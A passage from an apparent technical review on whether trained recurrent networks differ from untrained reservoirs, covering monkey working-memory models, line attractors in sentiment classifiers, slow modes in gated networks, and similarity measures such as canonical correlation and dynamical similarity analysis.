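The reservoir scored 20 per cent at writing the digits, which does not show that random weights fail to distinguish the sounds. The writing task was close to the worst case for a chaotic network because the readouts needed the same trajectory on every trial, with no input to hold it in place and with noise that chaos amplifies. Engineers had already used echo state networks for speech recognition, as Zhang and Bowman mention. A readout trained to name the digit at the end of the recording would have directly tested whether the reservoir could distinguish the sounds.

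Goudar and Buonomano kept the gain at 1.6, so their experiment also lacks the tuned reservoir described in the first section. Below a gain of 1, the slowest component of the activity fades as $e^{-(1-g)t/\tau}$, at least while the activity is small. At a gain of 0.6, less than 1 per cent of it would remain after the 300-millisecond gap. At 0.95, about 55 per cent would remain when the writing began and 7 per cent a second later. This fading trace would be repeatable, and a readout might use it to draw the digit, although noise would probably spoil the later strokes. Such a reservoir could plausibly beat 20 per cent, but it seems much less likely to match 98.7 per cent.

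The researchers did vary the strength of the input, which also affects chaos. Stronger input suppressed the reservoir's own activity and made its responses to recordings of the same digit more similar, but it also made its responses to different digits more similar. This suggests that removing chaos is not enough for good discrimination. However, varying input strength is a poor substitute for varying gain, because very strong input pushes the units into the flat parts of tanh.

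Another of their experiments gives better evidence of learning and does not depend on the reservoir being chaotic. They made artificial recordings that differed from the template as much as natural ones did, but with the differences rearranged across the frequency channels. The trained network's trajectories stayed closer to the template's for natural recordings, including ones not used in training, than for artificial ones. The reservoir's trajectories deviated from the template's by large and similar amounts for all these recordings.

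Lowering a random network's gain would not produce this pattern, because it would shrink natural and artificial differences about equally. Each frequency channel feeds its own group of units through independent random weights, so the network should not systematically suppress one combination of channels more than another of the same size. A network can suppress mainly the natural differences only if its recurrent weights reflect how people's pronunciation varies.

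When recordings of a digit were played at different speeds, the slow and fast versions followed roughly parallel paths in the trained network, with the slow version taking a wider path at a lower speed. The reservoir did the same to a lesser extent, because the basic mechanism comes from the update rule rather than from training. The units partly add up their input over time, and the integral of $\cos(\omega t)$ is $\sin(\omega t)/\omega$, so slower input produces wider excursions. Training made the paths more similar and their speeds more proportional to the input's, which improved performance at speeds outside the training range.

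Training can also succeed without removing chaos. The later *Computation-through-Dynamics Toolkit* includes a network that started near the edge of chaos and learned to report whether two cues separated by a delay were the same. After training, nearby trajectories still drifted apart, yet the network gave the correct answer when the response was due. Training therefore does not always produce a stable tube, and a network without one may still have learned the task.

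### Three models of a monkey's memory

Neuroscientists face a similar problem with brain recordings, where they cannot inspect the weights. In a much-studied task used by Ranulfo Romo and colleagues, a probe vibrates against a monkey's finger at one frequency and, after a delay of 3 or 6 seconds, at another. The monkey then reports which frequency was higher. During the delay, some neurons in its prefrontal cortex fire at a rate that consistently reflects the first frequency, but for most neurons the relation between firing rate and frequency changes over time.

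Barak, Sussillo and colleagues (2013), in *From Fixed Points to Chaos*, compared these recordings with three models. The first was a hand-designed line attractor, which stores the first frequency as a position along a line. The second was a chaotic network with random recurrent weights and a trained linear readout. The third began as a random network, and training on the task then adjusted both its recurrent weights and its readout.

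| Model | What it reproduced | Where it fell short |
|---|---|---|
| Designed line attractor | neurons with a steady relation to the first frequency | the many neurons whose relation to it changes |
| Random network, trained readout | task performance and much of the variety among neurons | the steadily tuned neurons |
| Trained from a random start | a mixture of steady and changing responses; the best match overall | some remaining features of the data |

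The random network did the task surprisingly well, and no model matched every feature of the recordings. Barak and colleagues suggested that a prefrontal network might start out random with respect to the task and rely on a learned readout. With more training, its recurrent connections would change, and more neurons would develop a steady relation to the frequency. Recordings from fully trained monkeys cannot test this prediction because it concerns changes during learning.

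Nor does the variety among neurons rule out a line attractor. Imagine two neurons whose activity depends on the remembered frequency $f$ as

$$r_1 = \bigl(1 + s(t)\bigr) f, \qquad r_2 = \bigl(1 - s(t)\bigr) f.$$

If $s(t)$ drifts from −2 to 2 during the delay, the first neuron fires less for higher frequencies at the start and more at the end, while the second does the opposite. Their sum is always $2f$, so the pair stores the frequency perfectly even though each neuron's code looks unstable on its own. A designed model could therefore gain much of the missing variety by adding changing activity that cancels in the readout. Similarly, a trained network can retain variety from its random starting weights without using it.

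Other mechanisms could also solve the task. *Timing over Tuning* describes a model in which the activity drifts slowly instead of holding its value. The network loses the exact frequency but preserves the order, since a higher first frequency still leaves more activity than a lower one. If the activity fades by the same proportion on every trial, the network can amplify what remains before comparing it with the second vibration. This model does not need the very precise connections that a line attractor requires.

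Cueva, Marcos and colleagues (2018) have since narrowed the choice with a different measurement. In *Delay activity dynamics*, they compared recordings from four experiments, including the vibration task, with attractor networks, chaotic reservoirs and trained networks. They first tested whether a classifier could tell from the neurons' activity how much time had passed. It cannot do so at a fixed point, because the activity stops changing. In the vibration task, the classifier could distinguish moments more than a second apart but did poorly on closer ones, so the activity was changing slowly.

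Cueva and colleagues then counted how many dimensions the activity had covered by each point in the delay. In a chaotic reservoir stabilised to make its trajectories repeatable, the count kept rising throughout the delay. In the monkeys' neural activity, it levelled off after an initial rapid rise. Networks trained on the tasks showed the same slow, low-dimensional activity as the monkeys, although they were trained only to produce the correct outputs, without neural data. Cueva and colleagues concluded that the recordings were incompatible with both simple attractors and rapidly varying reservoirs.

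Their qualification about speed matters because a random network below the chaotic range would also cover few dimensions once only its slowest components remained. Making those components last is difficult, however. With the digit network's 25-millisecond units, the gain would have to be about 0.992 for the slowest component to keep 37 per cent of its size after 3 seconds. With slower units, a lower gain would be enough. The dimension count is therefore good evidence against a fast chaotic reservoir, but it does not establish that the recurrent connections were learned.

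Recordings from monkeys before and after training come closer to an untrained control. The pattern of prefrontal activity that represents a stimulus had been seen to rotate during memory tasks, and many researchers thought this protected the memory from distractions. *Prefrontal neuronal dynamics in the absence of task execution* (2024) reports such rotations in monkeys that had never learned a memory task and were only looking at familiar images. Some features of the rotations stayed very similar after the monkeys learned such a task, although training also had significant effects. The result shows that the rotations can arise without learning a memory task, but it does not support the reservoir model in particular, because an untrained monkey's cortex is far from random.

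## Line attractors and low-dimensional activity in sentiment classifiers

Researchers designed the line attractor in the monkey study by hand. Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, found one in networks that had only been trained to judge whether a review is positive or negative. (The next section covers line attractors in networks that add up noisy evidence.)

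They trained LSTMs, GRUs, plain tanh networks and update-gate networks, which have a simpler gated design. The training data came from Yelp reviews, IMDB film reviews and the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of sentences from film reviews. Their baseline was a "bag of words" classifier, which adds up a score for each word and ignores word order.

| Dataset | Size | Bag of words | Plain tanh | Update-gate | GRU | LSTM |
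|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 500,000 reviews | 93.4% | 93.0% | 95.7% | 95.8% | 95.1% |
| IMDB | 50,000 reviews | 88.5% | 87.1% | 88.0% | 86.9% | 86.9% |
| Stanford | 11,855 sentences | 79.7% | 78.1% | 77.7% | 80.3% | 80.1% |

The baseline beat all four networks on IMDB and came within about half a point of the best one on the Stanford sentences. The gated networks had a clear lead only on Yelp. A network could therefore achieve most of this accuracy by keeping a running total of positive and negative words, and Maheswaranathan and colleagues concluded that this is mostly what the networks do.

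### How the network keeps a running total

To find where a network stores the total, the researchers ran the usual search for fixed points, with the input set to zero. They minimised

$$q(h) = \frac{1}{N}\,\lVert h - F(h, 0)\rVert^2,$$

where $N$ is the number of hidden dimensions, and accepted any point with $q$ below $10^{-8}$. The roughly 500 points they found for each architecture therefore include slow points. In the Yelp LSTM, their main example, the points lay along a single curve.

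Near one of these points, a small displacement $\Delta h$ approximately follows a linear rule:

$$\Delta h_t = J_{\text{rec}}\,\Delta h_{t-1} + J_{\text{inp}}\,x_t.$$

Here $J_{\text{rec}}$ is the Jacobian with respect to the previous state, and $J_{\text{inp}}$ is the matching matrix for the word vector $x_t$. A word that comes $k$ steps before the end of the review then changes the final state by

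$$J_{\text{rec}}^k J_{\text{inp}}\,x = \sum_a \lambda_a^k\; r_a\,(\ell_a^\top J_{\text{inp}}\,x).$$

Each term of the sum is a "mode". The left eigenvector $\ell_a$ determines how strongly a word affects the mode, the right eigenvector $r_a$ is the direction in which the word moves the state, and the eigenvalue $\lambda_a$ sets how fast the effect fades. If $\lambda_1$ is 1, the effect in the first mode does not fade, so a word counts the same wherever it appears in the review. The state's position along $r_1$ is then the sum of the scores $\ell_1^\top J_{\text{inp}}\,x$ of all the words so far.

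An effect along a mode with eigenvalue $\lambda$ shrinks to 37 per cent after $\tau = 1/|\ln|\lambda||$ words. In the Yelp LSTM, $\tau$ was about 1,000 words for the slowest mode and about 100 for each of the next two. The average review has about 175 words, so by the end of it 84 per cent of the first word's effect remains in the slowest mode and 17 per cent in each of the next two.

The researchers then computed the scores of 100 positive, 100 negative and 100 neutral words, chosen with the bag-of-words classifier. Positive and negative words had scores of opposite sign, and neutral words had scores near zero. The slow direction $r_1$ ran along the curve of fixed points, which was aligned with the readout. Reading "delicious" therefore pushes the state towards one end of the curve and reading "horrible" towards the other, and the readout measures the state's position along it.

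The linear description is good for single steps, with an error of about 10 per cent. The errors build up over a whole review, and the linearised LSTM classifies much worse than the original. A linear network trained from scratch performed within about 3 per cent of the LSTM, so the task needs little more than a running total.

Word order still matters in phrases such as "not bad". Maheswaranathan and Sussillo's follow-up, *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (2020), trained a GRU on a toy task in which "not" reversed the next four words and "extremely" strengthened the next one. The trained GRU again had a line of slow points, each with one eigenvalue very close to 1, while modes that decayed faster handled the two modifiers.

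### Which steps had an untrained comparison

| Finding | What the study compared it with |
|---|---|
| Hidden states vary in only a few directions | the same kind of network before training |
| Fixed points lie along a line | nothing |
| The slowest mode outlasts a review | nothing |
| The slow direction runs along the line | random unit vectors |
| The line runs in the direction of the readout | nothing |
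| Positive and negative words push in opposite directions | neutral words |
| Different networks use the same mechanism | other trained networks |

Only the first finding had an untrained control. The researchers recorded the LSTM's hidden states over 1,000 test reviews before and after training. After training, the first two or three principal components explained about 90 per cent of the variance, which had been spread over many more components before training. The paper's appendix repeats the comparison for the other architectures and datasets.

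The random unit vectors are a weak control because any network with one very slow mode would probably pass the test. Move a distance $\varepsilon$ away from a fixed point along $r_1$, and the state changes by only $(1-\lambda_1)\,\varepsilon$ per step. The search accepts the new point as long as

$$\varepsilon < \frac{\sqrt{N \times 10^{-8}}}{1-\lambda_1}.$$

With 128 dimensions and a $\tau$ of 1,000 words, this limit is about 1.1. A single true fixed point would show up as a line about 2.3 units long, pointing along $r_1$ whether or not the network had learned anything. The plots of the Yelp LSTM span about 16 units, so one fixed point with that $\tau$ would not account for a line across the whole plot, but one with a $\tau$ of 10,000 would. Maheswaranathan and colleagues report similar results with other thresholds, which is somewhat reassuring, but running the same search on an untrained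 network would have been a better test.

### Few dimensions can come from a simple input

The difference in dimensionality before and after training depends on the input, so it may be weaker evidence of learning than it seems. In *Exploring strategy differences between humans and monkeys with recurrent neural networks*, Tsuda, Richmond and Sejnowski (2023) trained LSTMs on memory tasks that an earlier study had given to humans and monkeys. In one task, the network receives four cues in a row and must report whether the last matches the first. The network they analysed most closely had 25 units and received each cue as a number from 1 to 5, along with its own previous action and reward.

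They examined the network before training, after 20,000 trials and after 50,000. The first three principal components explained over 85 per cent of the variance at all three stages, but the arrangement of the states changed. Before training, states from different moments in a trial were mixed together. After 20,000 trials they followed the order of the cues, and after 50,000 the first and last cues moved the state in a different direction from the two distractors in between.

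The simple input probably explains why even the untrained network's activity had so few dimensions. For this analysis, Tsuda and colleagues used only correct trials that followed a correct trial, so the cue was almost the only input that varied. As the calculation in the first section showed, a random network that mostly retains the last three values of a single number will look about three-dimensional. When the researchers gave each cue its own input channel, the minimum share they report for three components fell to 72 per cent.

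The Yelp networks, by contrast, receive a different vector for each word in a large vocabulary. If those vectors are random before training, they push the state in many directions. Training could reduce the number of dimensions the activity occupies just by changing the word vectors, so that most words barely move the state and the rest move it along one line. Comparing the networks before and after training cannot separate this effect from a change in the recurrent weights. An experimenter would have to combine the trained word vectors with new random recurrent weights to tell them apart.

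In the memory task, the arrangement of the states also predicted behaviour. After 20,000 trials the networks, like the monkeys, were more likely to report a false match if the last cue had also appeared recently. The identity of the first cue mattered too, so the networks were not simply responding to recent repeats. Among trials where cue 1 came second and last, those that began with cue 2 produced 68 per cent of the false matches, and those that began with cue 5 produced 0.3 per cent. In the trained networks, states for sequences beginning with 2 lay next to those for sequences beginning with 1, so the readout confused them more often. The number of dimensions hardly differed between the three stages and could not have predicted these errors.

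### Slow directions in random gated networks

A slow mode is not proof of learning either. Can, Krishnamurthy and Schwab (2020), in *Gating creates slow modes and controls phase-space complexity in GRUs and LSTMs*, calculated the eigenvalues of large gated networks with random weights. For an LSTM at rest, with all states at zero, the eigenvalues that matter for memory fill a disc evenly. Its centre is at $\sigma(b_f)$ and its radius is $\sigma(b_i)\,\sigma(b_o)\,g$, where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, $g$ is the gain, and $b_f$, $b_i$ and $b_o$ are the starting biases of the forget, input and output gates. The slowest mode lies at the disc's right-hand edge:

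$$\lambda_{\max} = \sigma(b_f) + \sigma(b_i)\,\sigma(b_o)\,g.$$

With a gain of 1 and the other two biases at zero, this becomes $\sigma(b_f) + 0.25$. Programmers often initialize the forget bias to 1 to help the network retain information, and this strongly affects the slowest mode.

| Network | Largest eigenvalue | $\tau$ in words | Effect left after 175 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random LSTM, forget bias 0 | 0.75 | 3.5 | practically none |
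| Random LSTM, forget bias 1 | 0.981 | 52 | 3.5% |
| Random LSTM, forget bias 1.09 | 0.998 | about 600 | 75% |
| LSTM trained on Yelp | 0.999 | about 1,000 | 84% |

A small change in one bias can thus give a random LSTM a mode that outlasts a review. In a network of ordinary size, the exact figure would vary between random draws of the weights. The random LSTM still doesn't have a line attractor like the trained one's, because its eigenvalues fill the disc evenly and its slowest mode has many close neighbours. In the trained LSTM, the slowest mode lasted about ten times as long as the next two.

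Can and colleagues also found slow modes that do not depend on the bias. If the random weights into the forget gates of an LSTM, or the update gates of a GRU, are large enough, each gate is almost always either fully open or fully closed. A unit whose gate stays open copies its old value at each step, which gives an eigenvalue of 1. With zero bias, about half of the gates are open at any moment, so a network of 128 units would have roughly 64 slow modes. The trained Yelp LSTM had one very slow mode and a few moderately slow ones.

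Can and colleagues mention the 2019 line attractors and point out that such near-stability is generic in networks with switch-like gates. But this behavior requires much larger weights than usual. Their example GRU with strongly clustered eigenvalues had a gain of 10 on the update gate, about 17 times PyTorch's default. The result therefore shows that random gated networks can be nearly stable in this way, but it provides little evidence about the untrained networks in the sentiment study.

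In *Theory of gating in recurrent neural networks*, Krishnamurthy, Can and Schwab (2020) used a continuous-time version of the model to test whether such a random network can store a running total. They applied an input for ten times a unit's own time constant. The network added up input along a slow direction and retained the result long after the input stopped, while the effect of input in other directions soon faded. The memory was only approximate because the state was slightly unstable and would eventually drift away.

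*Emergence of robust memory manifolds* (2021) notes that, without gating, a random network of this type has no stable fixed points if its gain is above 1. Below 1, only a gain very close to 1 gives a long memory. A line attractor in a plain tanh network is therefore better evidence of learning than one in an LSTM. The plain networks in the sentiment study mostly showed the same mechanism, although the one trained on Yelp also had an unstable oscillation.

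### Does the number of slow directions fit the task?

A random network's slow modes depend on its weights and gates, not on the number of classes in the task. If training creates the modes, their number should change with the task. Aitken, Ramasesh and colleagues (2020) tested this in *The Geometry of Integration in Text Classification RNNs* by training networks to sort texts into more than two classes. A network choosing among $N$ classes needs to track only $N-1$ relative scores, so three classes should produce a triangle of slow points in a plane, and four should produce a tetrahedron.

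Both shapes appeared in networks trained on news articles. On artificial texts with $N$ classes, for $N$ up to ten, $N-1$ dimensions captured more than 95 per cent of the variance. The linearised dynamics were consistent with this, with two slow modes for three classes and three for four. A network trained to predict two emotion labels independently, so that a text could have both or neither, used two dimensions, whereas ordinary two-class classification needs only one.

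At PyTorch's default gain, an untrained plain network would need about nine dimensions to reach the 95 per cent variance threshold on the artificial texts with three classes, whereas the trained networks needed two. The four words in the vocabulary differ from one another in three dimensions, and the three most recent words account for 96 per cent of the variance in the untrained network's states. As in the odour experiments, such differences between tasks are strong evidence of learning.

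The number of dimensions matches the number of classes less closely than the formula suggests. Networks that predicted star ratings used two dimensions for both three and five classes, roughly one for how positive a review is and one for how intense it is. Aitken and colleagues could predict this from word counts in the training data. But they found that a stronger penalty on large weights reduced the number of dimensions, so that number alone does not identify what the network tracks.

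Sanchez-Karhunen, Quesada-Moreno and Gutiérrez-Naranjo (2026), in *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem*, trained small networks to recognise which of seven things a user wants, such as a weather forecast or a song. The formula predicts six dimensions, but networks with 20 units needed only four or five, and the number varied with the sizes of the word vectors and the hidden layer. The search found a handful of separate stable points and saddles rather than a continuous surface of slow points. The final states formed a tight cluster for each intent, and each intent's readout direction had a cosine similarity of 0.93 to 0.96 with its cluster, where 1 is perfect alignment.

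The study used ten random seeds for training but reports no untrained or shuffled control. A random network with a short memory would probably do worse on these clusters, because it would group sentences by their last few words, and the word that reveals the intent can come first, as "Play" does in "Play twenties on Groove Shark". The number of dimensions is harder to judge, since word vectors with only 10 or 16 entries already limit it.

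A second dataset, of air travel questions, provides a rough substitute for the missing control because some intents had very few training examples. All eight intents with more than 50 examples had a readout alignment of at least 0.88, whereas the other eight ranged from 0.24 to 0.94. The separation of an intent's states from the rest was less closely related to the number of examples. Requests for a flight number had only 12 training examples, yet they separated almost as well as the largest class, which had 3,666. Their readout alignment was 0.57, and the network misclassified six of the eight test examples. Such requests tend to share their wording, so even a random network might group them. The comparison is weak evidence that readout alignment depends more on training than clustering does, because several intents had fewer than ten test examples.

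### What an untrained network would lack

The clearest sign of learning in the sentiment networks is that positive and negative words push the state in opposite directions along the slow mode. An untrained network has received no labels, so if its word vectors are random, the scores for "delicious" and "horrible" come from the same distribution. The average scores for 100 positive and 100 negative words would then typically differ by only about 0.14 standard deviations.

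An untrained readout would also not align with the line, because it points in a random direction. This test is weaker if an experimenter refits the readout, since fitting turns it towards whatever direction carries sentiment. A contracting network would also lack a long line of stable points, because it has only one fixed point. Random gated networks can have more than one, but they would normally have many slow directions, and the number of slow directions would not depend on the number of classes.

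However, even a network with all these properties could have random recurrent weights. Suppose an experimenter takes the random LSTM with a forget bias of 1.09, freezes its recurrent weights and trains only the word vectors and the readout. Training could give each word a vector whose score along the slow mode matches its weight in the bag-of-words classifier, and could turn the readout towards $r_1$. Positive and negative words would then push the state in opposite directions along a slow, well-aligned mode, and the network might classify nearly as well as the word-counting baseline, which beat every trained network in the study on IMDB.

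## Context-dependent integration: trained networks that resemble untrained ones

A sentiment classifier adds up the scores of all the words it reads. In context-dependent integration, a standard task in neuroscience, a network receives two streams of noisy numbers and a context signal that indicates which stream to add up and which to ignore. The group that ran the sentiment study used this task to show that a trained network's hidden states can resemble those of an untrained network more than those of another trained network.

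The result comes at the end of a much larger survey, *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*. Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) wanted to know which properties of a trained network depend on the task and which depend on the modeller's choices. They combined four architectures (plain, update-gate, GRU and LSTM), two activation functions, three sizes and four penalties on large weights, for 96 configurations. The activation functions were tanh and the rectified linear function (ReLU), which sets negative values to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. They trained each configuration from 30 random starting points, which gave 2,880 networks per task.

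The first of three tasks was a memory task, in which the network had to hold the last non-zero value, +1 or −1, on each of three channels. In the second, it had to produce a sine wave at a frequency set by a constant input. The third was context-dependent integration over 30 steps. On each trial, each input stream had its own mean, drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, plus noise with a variance of 1.

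### How canonical correlation works

Canonical correlation analysis compares the activity of two networks in response to the same inputs. It finds a weighted sum of unit activities in each network such that the two sums correlate as strongly as possible. It then finds a second pair of sums, uncorrelated with the first, and so on.

Suppose $p$, $q$ and $r$ are uncorrelated signals. Network A has two units carrying $p$ and $q$, and network B has two units carrying $p+q$ and $p-q$. Adding B's units gives $2p$ and subtracting them gives $2q$, so both canonical correlations between A and B are 1, although no unit in B carries the same signal as a unit in A. Network C has two units carrying $p$ and $r$. Its canonical correlations with A are 1 and 0, an average of 0.5.

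The method ignores the size of each signal, so $q$ would count as much as $p$ even if it made up only 1 per cent of A's variance. The singular-vector variant, SVCCA, therefore first reduces each network to its leading principal components, typically enough to keep about 95 per cent of the variance. That step would remove $q$ from A, leaving only $p$, and raise the score between A and C from 0.5 to 1. The choice of cut-off can therefore change the result greatly.

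Maheswaranathan and colleagues used one minus the average correlation as the distance between two networks. In all three tasks, the trained networks clustered by architecture and by activation function. Centered kernel alignment (CKA), a related measure that gives more weight to high-variance directions, produced similar clusters.

### The comparison with untrained networks

In the final experiment, the researchers fed the integration inputs to trained and untrained plain networks. In their example, a trained tanh network had a higher canonical correlation with an untrained tanh network, and with an untrained ReLU network, than with a trained ReLU network. Across many networks, trained and untrained ReLU networks were on average closer to each other than to tanh networks. A high canonical correlation is therefore poor evidence that two networks have learned the same thing.

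Part of the explanation is that all the networks receive the same input. Suppose an untrained network retains only the last $m$ numbers in the relevant stream. After $t$ steps, the best linear estimate of the running total from those numbers explains a share

$$R^2 = \frac{m\,(t+3)}{t\,(m+3)}$$

of its variance across trials. With $m = 3$, roughly the memory of a plain network with PyTorch's default weights, this comes to 0.55 at the end of a 30-step trial, a correlation of 0.74. The untrained network does this well because each trial's mean affects every number in the stream, so the last few numbers carry information about the earlier ones. If the mean were always zero, the share would be only $m/t$, or 0.10, and the correlation 0.32.

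The activation function also shapes the hidden states, whatever the weights. For example, a tanh network and a ReLU network might each receive a single input $x$, distributed symmetrically around zero, and have units with no constant offset. In the tanh network, flipping the sign of $x$ flips the sign of every unit's activity, so the activity is a mixture of $x$ and other odd functions such as $x^3$. In the ReLU network, each unit responds to only one sign of $x$, and the units together carry $x$ and $|x|$. Both networks carry $x$, so the first canonical correlation between them is 1. The second is 0 because the rest of the tanh network's activity is odd and the rest of the ReLU network's is even. Between two ReLU networks, both correlations would be 1, even if only one of the networks had been trained.

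This explains the clusters, but not why the trained tanh network matches the untrained ReLU network more closely than it matches the trained ReLU network. Training may move the two kinds of network away from a linear response in different ways. A tanh unit's output levels off as the total grows, whereas a ReLU unit's output can grow without limit but cannot go below zero. Untrained networks have no large totals to store, so their responses may stay closer to linear.

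The experiment is mainly a reason for caution about the measure. It covers only plain networks, and the paper does not give the gain of the untrained ones. The experiment also does not show that training changed little, because a network needs only one direction in its hidden-state space to keep a running total, and an average over several directions can hide a large change in one.

### Fixed points without an untrained comparison

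The networks in the same survey were much more alike in their fixed points. In the memory task, they had the same eight stable fixed points that Sussillo and Barak had found, with unstable points between them. The researchers represented each network as a graph with the fixed points as nodes. To find the connections between nodes, they started the network 100 times from just beside each fixed point and recorded where it ended up. The graphs were very similar across architectures and activation functions.

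In the sine-wave task, each command frequency had a single fixed point, around which the state oscillated at close to the required frequency. In the integration task, every architecture had an approximate line attractor, but the agreement was weaker because the shapes of the attractors still clustered by activation function. Plain networks stored the total in a single mode with an eigenvalue of 1, while gated networks spread it over many slow modes.

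Neither the main text nor the appendices apply this analysis to untrained networks. How much the missing control matters depends on the task.

It matters least for the memory task, because a contracting network cannot have eight stable states. The graph comparison could not have scored such a network, because it requires the networks being compared to have equal numbers of fixed points. For the same reason, the researchers had to discard some trained networks (fewer than 10 per cent) that had an unusual number of fixed points.

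In the sine-wave task, however, a contracting untrained network would also have exactly one fixed point for each command frequency, so the number of fixed points is not evidence of learning. Their stability is, because the fixed points in the trained networks were slightly unstable, with an oscillation at the right frequency, whereas those in a contracting network would be stable.

Whether slow modes are evidence of learned integration depends on the architecture. An untrained plain network with a spectral radius of 0.58 retains almost nothing of an input after 30 steps, so an eigenvalue of 1 in a trained plain network is good evidence of learning. But the slowest mode of a random LSTM with a forget bias of 1 retains 56 per cent of an input over 30 steps, as calculated in the section on sentiment classifiers. Some of the many slow modes in the trained gated networks may therefore come from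 the gates rather than from training.

Later papers tend to cite the survey without these qualifications. For example, *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026) states that networks trained on the same task converge to dynamically equivalent solutions.

### Dynamical similarity analysis

Finding fixed points requires access to the network's update rule, which nobody has for a brain. Ostrow, Eisen and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Geometry*, proposed a way to compare dynamics from recorded activity alone, which they called dynamical similarity analysis (DSA). It has three steps:

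1. Join each recorded state to several earlier ones. In this larger space, a nonlinear system behaves almost linearly.
2. Fit a matrix $A$ that predicts the next joined state from the current one.
3. Rotate or reflect one network's matrix to match the other's as closely as possible, and take the remaining difference as the distance:

$$d(A_1, A_2) = \min_{C}\, \lVert A_1 - C A_2 C^{-1} \rVert, \qquad C^\top C = I.$$

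A rotation changes the coordinates but not the eigenvalues of $A$, so the distance between two networks with differently shaped trajectories can be near zero if their activity evolves in the same way.

DSA did well on systems with known dynamics. The researchers built three kinds of noisy network, with either two stable states, a line attractor or a single stable point, and tuned the inputs so that the average trajectories looked the same. A classifier given the DSA distances identified the three kinds almost perfectly. In another test, the distances between 240 networks trained on the three-channel memory task were close to zero, and a classifier could barely distinguish their architectures.

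These tests included no untrained networks. All 240 networks received the same 64 input sequences, so some of their similarity may have come from the input.

### Does it separate trained from untrained networks?

Guilhot, Wójcik and colleagues (2024) compared trained and untrained networks in *Dynamical similarity analysis can identify compositional dynamics developing in RNNs*. The networks received two noisy signals and, after a delay, had to output which had been lower on average. Some networks were trained only on this task. Others were first trained on parts of it, such as choosing the higher signal or waiting through a delay, and a third group was untrained. Each group had 72 networks, and the researchers compared only networks with matching settings.

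The median DSA distance from the networks that had practised every part was 0.271 to networks trained directly on the full task, 0.341 to those that had practised only some parts, and 0.600 to untrained ones. The researchers also measured each group's distance from the directly trained networks and tested whether untrained networks were further away than fully practised ones. They repeated the test with CKA and with Procrustes analysis, which rotates one set of trajectories to fit another. They then did the same for Mamba, an architecture whose state updates linearly, with coefficients that depend on the input.

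| Measure | Recurrent networks, p-value | Mamba, p-value |
|---|---|---|
| DSA | $2.5 \times 10^{-10}$ | 0.75 |
| CKA | 0.92 | $1.3 \times 10^{-26}$ |
| Procrustes | 0.71 | $2.1 \times 10^{-26}$ |

Only DSA detected the effect of training in the recurrent networks, while only the two measures of shape, CKA and Procrustes, detected it in Mamba. Guilhot and colleagues suggest that Mamba learns simple tasks much as a reservoir does, by leaving the dynamics of its hidden state almost unchanged and adjusting the layers that read it. This would fit the good results of frozen linear recurrent units in the section on belief states. But the very small p-values for CKA and Procrustes show that the hidden states did change, and DSA may have missed the change.

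One weakness of the result for recurrent networks is that the untrained networks did not have a tuned gain. DSA is sensitive to how fast activity fades, so part of the distance of 0.600 may reflect the untrained networks' short memory. Another control partly addresses this by keeping the recurrent weights random and training only the input weights. These networks also differed significantly from the fully trained ones ($p = 3.2 \times 10^{-4}$), which suggests that learned recurrent weights matter.

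The second weakness is that the analysis joined 33 states taken six steps apart, so each joined state covered nearly all of the recording's 200 steps and left only a few transitions per trial to fit. The researchers chose these settings using simulated attractors, and report that other settings changed the numbers but not the overall pattern. *Comparing noisy neural population dynamics using optimal transport distances* (2024) also warns that DSA needs a well-tuned delay to capture nonlinear dynamics.

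### When the input looks like the network

DSA never sees the input, which causes a deeper problem. Consider a single unit that keeps a fraction $a$ of its activity at each step, and an input that keeps a fraction $\phi$ of its own previous value:

$$h_t = a\,h_{t-1} + x_t, \qquad x_t = \phi\,x_{t-1} + \text{noise}.$$

Eliminating the input gives

$$h_t = (a+\phi)\,h_{t-1} - a\phi\,h_{t-2} + \text{noise}.$$

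Swapping $a$ and $\phi$ leaves this equation unchanged. A unit with $a = 0.5$ that receives a slow input with $\phi = 0.9$ therefore produces the same kind of activity as a unit with $a = 0.9$ that receives a fast input with $\phi = 0.5$. With enough data, DSA would give them a distance of zero, although the second unit has a much longer memory.

In *Heterogeneous Effect of Input and Task-optimization on the Dynamics of RNNs*, Fakharian, Ghalambor and colleagues (2025) found that the structure of the input was the main influence on network dynamics overall, although the results varied widely with the architecture and the pair of tasks. They trained plain networks, GRUs and LSTMs on four tasks, including a context-dependent decision. They used DSA to compare trained with untrained networks on the same task inputs, and to compare the trained networks' dynamics on task inputs with their dynamics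 on random noise. The study was small, with five random seeds per architecture. Its finding does not contradict the distances of 0.271 and 0.600, because those came from networks that all received inputs from one task, so differences in input could not separate the groups.

Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2026), in *InputDSA*, extended the method to include the input. They fit

$$h_{t+1} = A h_t + B u_t,$$

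where $u_t$ is the input, and compare the recurrent part $A$ and the input part $B$ separately. They tested it on random networks of 20 units, of which the analysis could see only two. The task was to group the networks by their recurrent weights, despite differences in their input weights. On a scale where 1 means perfectly separated groups, InputDSA scored 0.94 and the original method 0.6.

This shows that the method can tell one random network from another, but not that it can tell trained networks from untrained ones. The closest test used simulated flies that had to find the source of an odour. Of 15 trained agents, the researchers compared the best five, which succeeded in 20 to 65 per cent of attempts, with five that never succeeded. The two groups differed in their input-driven dynamics but not significantly in their recurrent dynamics. With only five agents per group, the test could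 easily have missed a moderate difference.

Successful agents can also have similar recurrent dynamics even when their recurrent weights are untrained. Mai and Clarke (2026), in *Analyzing the Dynamics of WSBM-based Echo State Networks using InputDSA*, built 100 fixed reservoirs with the same spectral radius and trained only the policy that acted on their states. On a simulated swimming task, the ten best reservoirs were more similar to one another than the ten worst were, in both recurrent and input-driven dynamics. This may be partly because agents that swim well receive similar observations. Huang and colleagues warn that the two kinds of dynamics are hard to separate when the input depends on the state, as it does here.

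Mai and Clarke trained each reservoir only once, so luck in training may have affected which ones ranked highest. They also had to replace the fitting method that Huang and colleagues recommend, because it was numerically unstable on their reservoirs and produced distances above a million.

### What a distance can establish

Even without an input, a DSA distance is hard to interpret. Two systems are conjugate, and in that sense compute in the same way, if relabelling the states of one turns its trajectories into those of the other. *Beyond DSA* (Godara, Tay and Mattar, 2026) shows that finding the best rotation is not enough to determine whether such a relabelling exists. Some conjugate systems have a large DSA distance because the correct relabelling stretches the space unevenly, and some systems that are not conjugate have a distance of zero.

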